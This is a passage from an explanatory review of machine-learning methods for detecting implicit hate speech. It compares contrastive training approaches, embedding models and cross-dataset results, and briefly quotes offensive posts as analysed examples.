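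Lᵢ = −ln[exp(sᵢₚ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ)]

4. Combine this with the usual cross-entropy loss and adjust the encoder to reduce both.

The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between close and distant texts. Suppose τ is 0.1, and a post has a similarity of 0.6 to its implied statement and similarities of 0.5 and 0.1 to two other texts. The fraction in the formula is 0.73, and the loss is 0.32. If training raises the 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers the 0.5 to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.05.

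ImpCon pulls each post towards its implied statement. Many differently worded posts share an implied statement, so this should also bring those posts closer to one another. Posts kept out of training had an average similarity to their implied statements of 0.68 after ImpCon, compared with 0.27 after ordinary training. But ImpCon also pushes each post away from everything else in the batch, even another post that implies the same thing.

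SharedCon, a method from 2024, saves annotation because it doesn't need written statements of what each post implies. It clusters posts that have the same label and similar meanings, then trains the model to represent posts in the same cluster similarly. The results depend on how good the clusters are.

Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, return to implied statements but change which texts the model pushes away. Their method, ImpSH, uses a triplet: a post, a text it should be close to and a text with the opposite label. Distance is d = 1 − cosine similarity, and the triplet loss is

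L = max(0, d₊ − d₋ + α)

Here d₊ is the distance to the implied statement and d₋ is the distance to the opposite-label post. The loss is zero when the opposite-label post is further away than the implied statement by at least the margin α. For harmless posts, ImpSH follows ImpCon and uses a copy of the post with synonyms substituted instead of an implied statement.

The post "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" implies that women are less qualified. Suppose this implied statement is at a distance of 0.4 from the post, the margin is 0.3, and the batch contains three harmless posts.

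| Harmless post | Distance from the hiring post | Loss if used |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about someone who said the same thing | 0.3 | 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.4 |
| News that a company is hiring more women | 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.2 |
| Remark about the weather | 0.9 | 0, because 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.3 is negative |

ImpSH chooses the closest post that is further away than the implied statement but within the margin. Here the distance must be between 0.4 and 0.7, so it chooses the news about hiring. If training then moves the implied statement to 0.3 and the news to 0.6, the loss is zero and this triplet stops affecting the model.

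Training on the weather post would not change the model, because the post is already far away. The complaint has the largest loss, but ImpSH skips it because training on the hardest cases can be unstable. Complaints that repeat a sexist remark are among the posts a moderation classifier most needs to tell apart from the remark itself, but ImpSH leaves them out whenever they are closer to the remark than the implied statement is.

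### How much it helps

Muhamad and Sari compared six ways of training the encoders BERT and HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on abusive text. Supervised contrastive training pulls together all posts with the same label. AugSH is the same as ImpSH, except that it replaces every implied statement with a synonym copy. Each cell shows macro-F1 for BERT and then HateBERT, averaged over four runs. The classifiers in the first table were trained on Latent Hatred.

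| Training method | Latent Hatred | Social Bias Inference Corpus | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.777, 0.765 | 0.569, 0.588 | 0.533, 0.548 |
| Supervised contrastive | 0.777, 0.769 | 0.598, 0.559 | 0.522, 0.527 |
| ImpCon | 0.780, 0.774 | 0.608, 0.639 | 0.579, 0.595 |
| SharedCon | 0.784, 0.771 | 0.652, 0.635 | 0.591, 0.577 |
| AugSH | 0.778, 0.772 | 0.592, 0.582 | 0.548, 0.548 |
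| ImpSH | 0.783, 0.764 | 0.614, 0.650 | 0.592, 0.608 |

In the second, they trained on the Social Bias Inference Corpus.

| Training method | Social Bias Inference Corpus | Latent Hatred | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.837, 0.841 | 0.597, 0.590 | 0.603, 0.602 |
| Supervised contrastive | 0.837, 0.843 | 0.594, 0.595 | 0.609, 0.593 |
| ImpCon | 0.838, 0.848 | 0.614, 0.601 | 0.612, 0.604 |
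| SharedCon | 0.838, 0.845 | 0.625, 0.593 | 0.620, 0.594 |
| AugSH | 0.823, 0.844 | 0.584, 0.600 | 0.606, 0.606 |
| ImpSH | 0.841, 0.844 | 0.618, 0.606 | 0.620, 0.604 |

The best contrastive training methods raised BERT's score from 0.569 to 0.652 on the Social Bias Inference Corpus and from 0.533 to 0.592 on DynaHate. A BERT classifier trained on those datasets scores 0.837 and 0.788, so contrastive training closed about 31% of the gap on the Social Bias Inference Corpus and 23% on DynaHate.

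Implied statements clearly helped the classifiers trained on Latent Hatred, where ImpSH beat AugSH on the other two datasets with both encoders. They helped much less in the second table. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because many posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus are offensive without implying anything about a group, so the classifier has no implied statement to learn from.

The ranking of the best methods is uncertain. HateBERT trained with ImpSH on the Social Bias Inference Corpus scored from 0.584 to 0.628 on Latent Hatred across runs, a wider range than the differences between methods in that column. Muhamad and Sari's evidence for choosing near misses over the hardest cases is also weak because it comes from a single run, in which near misses scored 0.629 on DynaHate and the hardest cases 0.602. Near misses averaged 0.604 over four runs.

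Other papers report similar problems. *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2024) reports that earlier contrastive methods had no significant advantage over cross-entropy alone. In the paper's rerun, ImpCon scored 0.546 on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, six points below its original score. The paper's own method, which also concentrates on hard cases, scored 0.640 on the same corpus with the RoBERTa encoder but only 0.495 on DynaHate.

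*Learn from Failure* (2025) first trains an ordinary classifier, then pulls together posts of the same class that the classifier got right and wrong. If the classifier recognises one hateful post because of a familiar topic word and misses another that lacks it, pulling the two together should reduce the word's influence. With BERT trained on Latent Hatred, this method scored 0.653 on the Social Bias Inference Corpus and 0.627 on DynaHate, the latter better than anything in the first table.

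ImpSH still makes some errors. Muhamad and Sari looked at which posts it placed closest together and found a DynaHate post abusing immigrants beside one that objected to such abuse. Another neighbour of the abusive post was "Rats are disgusting", which shared a word with the insult. In these cases, the model was still matching posts by vocabulary and topic rather than by the writer's attitude.

### Better embeddings

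A stronger encoder makes more difference than any of these training methods. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) started with general-purpose embedding models, which are used for tasks such as search. These models were built from larger language models or encoders and trained contrastively on large collections of text. The researchers added a small classifier and trained the whole system on Latent Hatred, then did the same with three ordinary language models for comparison. The table gives macro-F1.

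| Model | Parameters | Latent Hatred | Social Bias Inference Corpus | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.784 | 0.601 | 0.542 | 0.634 |
| Gemma | 7 billion | 0.778 | 0.645 | 0.552 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.770 | 0.640 | 0.567 | 0.714 |
| Stella | 1.5 billion | 0.797 | 0.726 | 0.632 | 0.802 |
| Jasper | 2 billion | 0.817 | 0.737 | 0.639 | 0.808 |
| NV-Embed, encoder unchanged | 7 billion | 0.798 | 0.727 | 0.656 | 0.766 |
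| NV-Embed | 7 billion | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.726 | 0.848 |

NV-Embed closed about three quarters of the gap between BERT trained on Latent Hatred and BERT trained on the target dataset, for both the Social Bias Inference Corpus and DynaHate. The comparison is rough because the studies divided the datasets differently. NV-Embed also scored higher than BERT when trained on the target datasets themselves, reaching 0.870 on the Social Bias Inference Corpus and 0.904 on DynaHate. Training on a different dataset therefore still lowered its score by 10 points on the first and 18 on the second, but by only two on ToxiGen.

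A model's general training in embedding text probably matters more than its size. Stella beat three language models several times larger. Even when Cheremetiev and colleagues left NV-Embed's encoder unchanged and trained only the small classifier on top, it beat every contrastive version of BERT on both of the other human-written datasets.

NV-Embed beat BERT by about four points on Latent Hatred, the source of the training posts, but by about 20 on each of the other two datasets. A developer who compared the models only on new posts from Latent Hatred would have missed most of this difference and might reasonably have chosen BERT, which is cheaper to run.

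Prompted language models can do without a training dataset altogether, but, as described earlier, they still often disagree with annotators about ordinary posts.

### What a drop in the score means

Performance drops between datasets partly because the datasets define hate differently. In these experiments, the hateful class from Latent Hatred contains only implicit hate against groups, because the researchers leave out the openly hateful tweets. The hateful class from the Social Bias Inference Corpus contains whatever annotators found offensive, including crude jokes that target no group. If a classifier trained on Latent Hatred labels such a joke as not hateful, that label is consistent with its training data, but the test counts it as a miss.

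The tests also mix veiled abuse with open abuse. A classifier trained on Latent Hatred has no openly hateful tweets to learn from but is then tested on DynaHate, which includes slurs and threats, so its score partly measures how well it handles open abuse. To measure generalisation to veiled abuse, researchers would have to report recall on the veiled posts separately.

Wrong or doubtful labels lower scores too. Cheremetiev and colleagues examined the tweets their classifiers got wrong with high confidence. One, about "brainwashing" white people to accept their own destruction, has the label "not hateful" in the Latent Hatred corpus. ElSherief and colleagues collected that corpus from hate groups' accounts, so many tweets in its harmless class are borderline.

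Still, differences in definition can't explain most of BERT's failure. NV-Embed was trained on the same Latent Hatred labels and faced the same change of definition, yet it scored 20 points higher on the Social Bias Inference Corpus. The 10 points that NV-Embed still loses could come largely from the change of definition, from real failures of understanding, or from both.

One way to separate these causes would be to relabel a sample of the test posts under the training dataset's rules. If the classifier's score recovered, the drop came from the difference in definitions. Another is to break the definition into parts, as *xList-Hate* (2026) does with a checklist that it tests on datasets with different guidelines. In principle, a platform could keep the same questions, such as whether a post demeans someone and whether it targets a group, and change only which answers count as hate.

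A high score can also be misleading. These datasets have been public for years, and a large model may have originally been trained on the test posts, or even their labels. Cheremetiev and colleagues found no mention of the datasets in the training details of their embedding models, but this is weak reassurance because text gathered from the web can include unlisted copies of a dataset.

The scores are weak evidence that NV-Embed had not memorised the labels. If it had, it should do extremely well after training on the same datasets, but it scored 0.812 on Latent Hatred and 0.870 on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, only a few points above BERT. It may still have learned from related text, such as discussions of the same jokes. Only testing a model on posts written after its training can rule that out.

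### When the targets are women

A classifier may learn the stereotypes about one group but not another. Kim and colleagues suspected this was why their classifier missed a joke about a person with anorexia, a condition that no tweet in its Latent Hatred training set mentions by name. A classifier trained mostly on examples of racism may miss coded misogyny for the same reason, because stereotypes about housework or promiscuity have little in common with those about crime or immigration.

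Gajewska (2026), in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, tested whether training on general harmful content carries over to detecting misogyny. The general dataset, BAN-PL, contains harmful posts that moderators removed from the Polish site Wykop.pl. The misogyny dataset contains 867 Facebook comments about a controversy involving Anna Lewandowska, a Polish influencer. HerBERT is a Polish encoder, and the two "Guard" models are existing safety classifiers that Gajewska did not train further. The scores are macro-F1.

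| Model | Training data | BAN-PL | Misogyny comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish BERT | BAN-PL | 0.875 | 0.568 |
| Polish BERT | Misogyny comments | – | 0.753 |
| HerBERT | BAN-PL | 0.830 | 0.507 |
| HerBERT | Misogyny comments | – | 0.760 |
| HerBERT-Guard | Safety data | 0.749 | 0.686 |
| Bielik-Guard | Safety data | 0.875 | 0.632 |

Both encoders lost more than 30 points. Training on fewer than 700 comments about the controversy recovered more than half of the loss. Without any such training, the safety classifiers, which had been trained on several kinds of harm, generalised better than the encoders. With only 174 test comments, each figure could be off by about seven points, but the drops are much larger.

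The site, topic and labelling rules changed along with the target, so it is harder to say how much of the loss came from the change of target. Gajewska's example of gender stereotyping is a comment saying that a peasant woman can leave the cowshed but the cowshed will never leave her, which seems to be at least as much about class as gender. The labels came from GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, with an expert deciding where they differed. In a separate check of 100 comments, GPT-5.5's labels matched an expert's 79% of the time, so a classifier that matches 75% of the labels may have little room to improve.

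The test also included open misogyny, such as a comment calling Lewandowska a whore, so the results don't show how much worse the classifiers did on coded remarks. A cleaner experiment would remove every post about women from one dataset, train on the rest and test on the removed posts. The site and the annotators would stay the same, and only the target would change.

### Other languages

Strong results in one language don't reliably predict strong results in another. Perspective, for example, gave the same insult very different scores in Hindi and English. Testing this properly would mean training a classifier on veiled abuse in one language and testing it in a second. Shared stereotypes, such as the idea that women belong at home, might carry over, but most puns and forum slang would not.

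Classifiers can miss veiled abuse even in the language they were trained on. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that models such as BanglaBERT, an encoder for Bangla, did well on standard Bangla datasets but much worse on implicit hate containing sarcasm or emojis. For a platform that operates in Bangla, this problem is probably more urgent than transfer from English.

### Later slang

New codes are the hardest case to test, because researchers have to wait for them to appear. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) approximated such a test by running 20 models on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. The paper attributes such declines to models relying on older meanings of words.

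Most of GPT-4o's decline probably occurred because hateful posts became a smaller share of the test, which lowers F1 even if a model is just as good as before. The change in share can be estimated from the scores of FLAN-T5-small, which apparently labelled every post harmless. If a share p of the posts is harmless, such a model has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p) for the harmless class. Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%.

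GPT-4o's scores on the 2017 data correspond to a recall of about 81% and a false-alarm rate of about 31%. If those rates had stayed the same, the change in the proportion of hateful posts would alone have lowered its F1 for hate to about 0.63. It scored 0.60, so there may have been some real deterioration, but not much. The posts were also no newer than GPT-4o's training data, which ran to October 2023, so the test did not cover slang coined after that date.

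In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and replaced a word in each with a recently coined word of the same meaning. A good classifier should give both versions the same label. GPT-4o gave different labels for 9.4% of the pairs and Perspective for 2.9%. The new words were mostly ordinary, like "doomscrolling", and only about 20 of the sentences seem to have been hateful, so the experiment is better evidence of how new words disrupt classification than of whether a classifier can recognise a new insult.

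Classifiers' performance on the usual datasets did not predict their performance in either experiment. The rank correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, and with 20 models all were compatible with no relation. Extra rounds of DynaHate training didn't help either. On the Reddit posts, the first-round classifier had the highest average of the four, although Vidgen and colleagues had found that classifiers trained on later rounds were harder to trick.

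Coded misogyny is particularly hard to detect when old words take on new meanings. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) list 19 words with both harmless and derogatory senses. One of their examples of a word changing meaning is "ratchet", a tool and also a misogynistic insult. They cite work by Florio and others in which macro-F1 fell by more than 10% to 15% on posts written long before or after the training data.

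Such a list can help researchers test whether a classifier distinguishes the two senses, but Wiktionary had already recorded the derogatory sense of every word on it. A current language model has probably learned a derogatory sense by the time Wiktionary records it. To find out how quickly a classifier goes out of date, a platform would have to freeze a copy, have people label a fresh sample of posts every few months, and compare the copy's recall and false-alarm rate across the samples.
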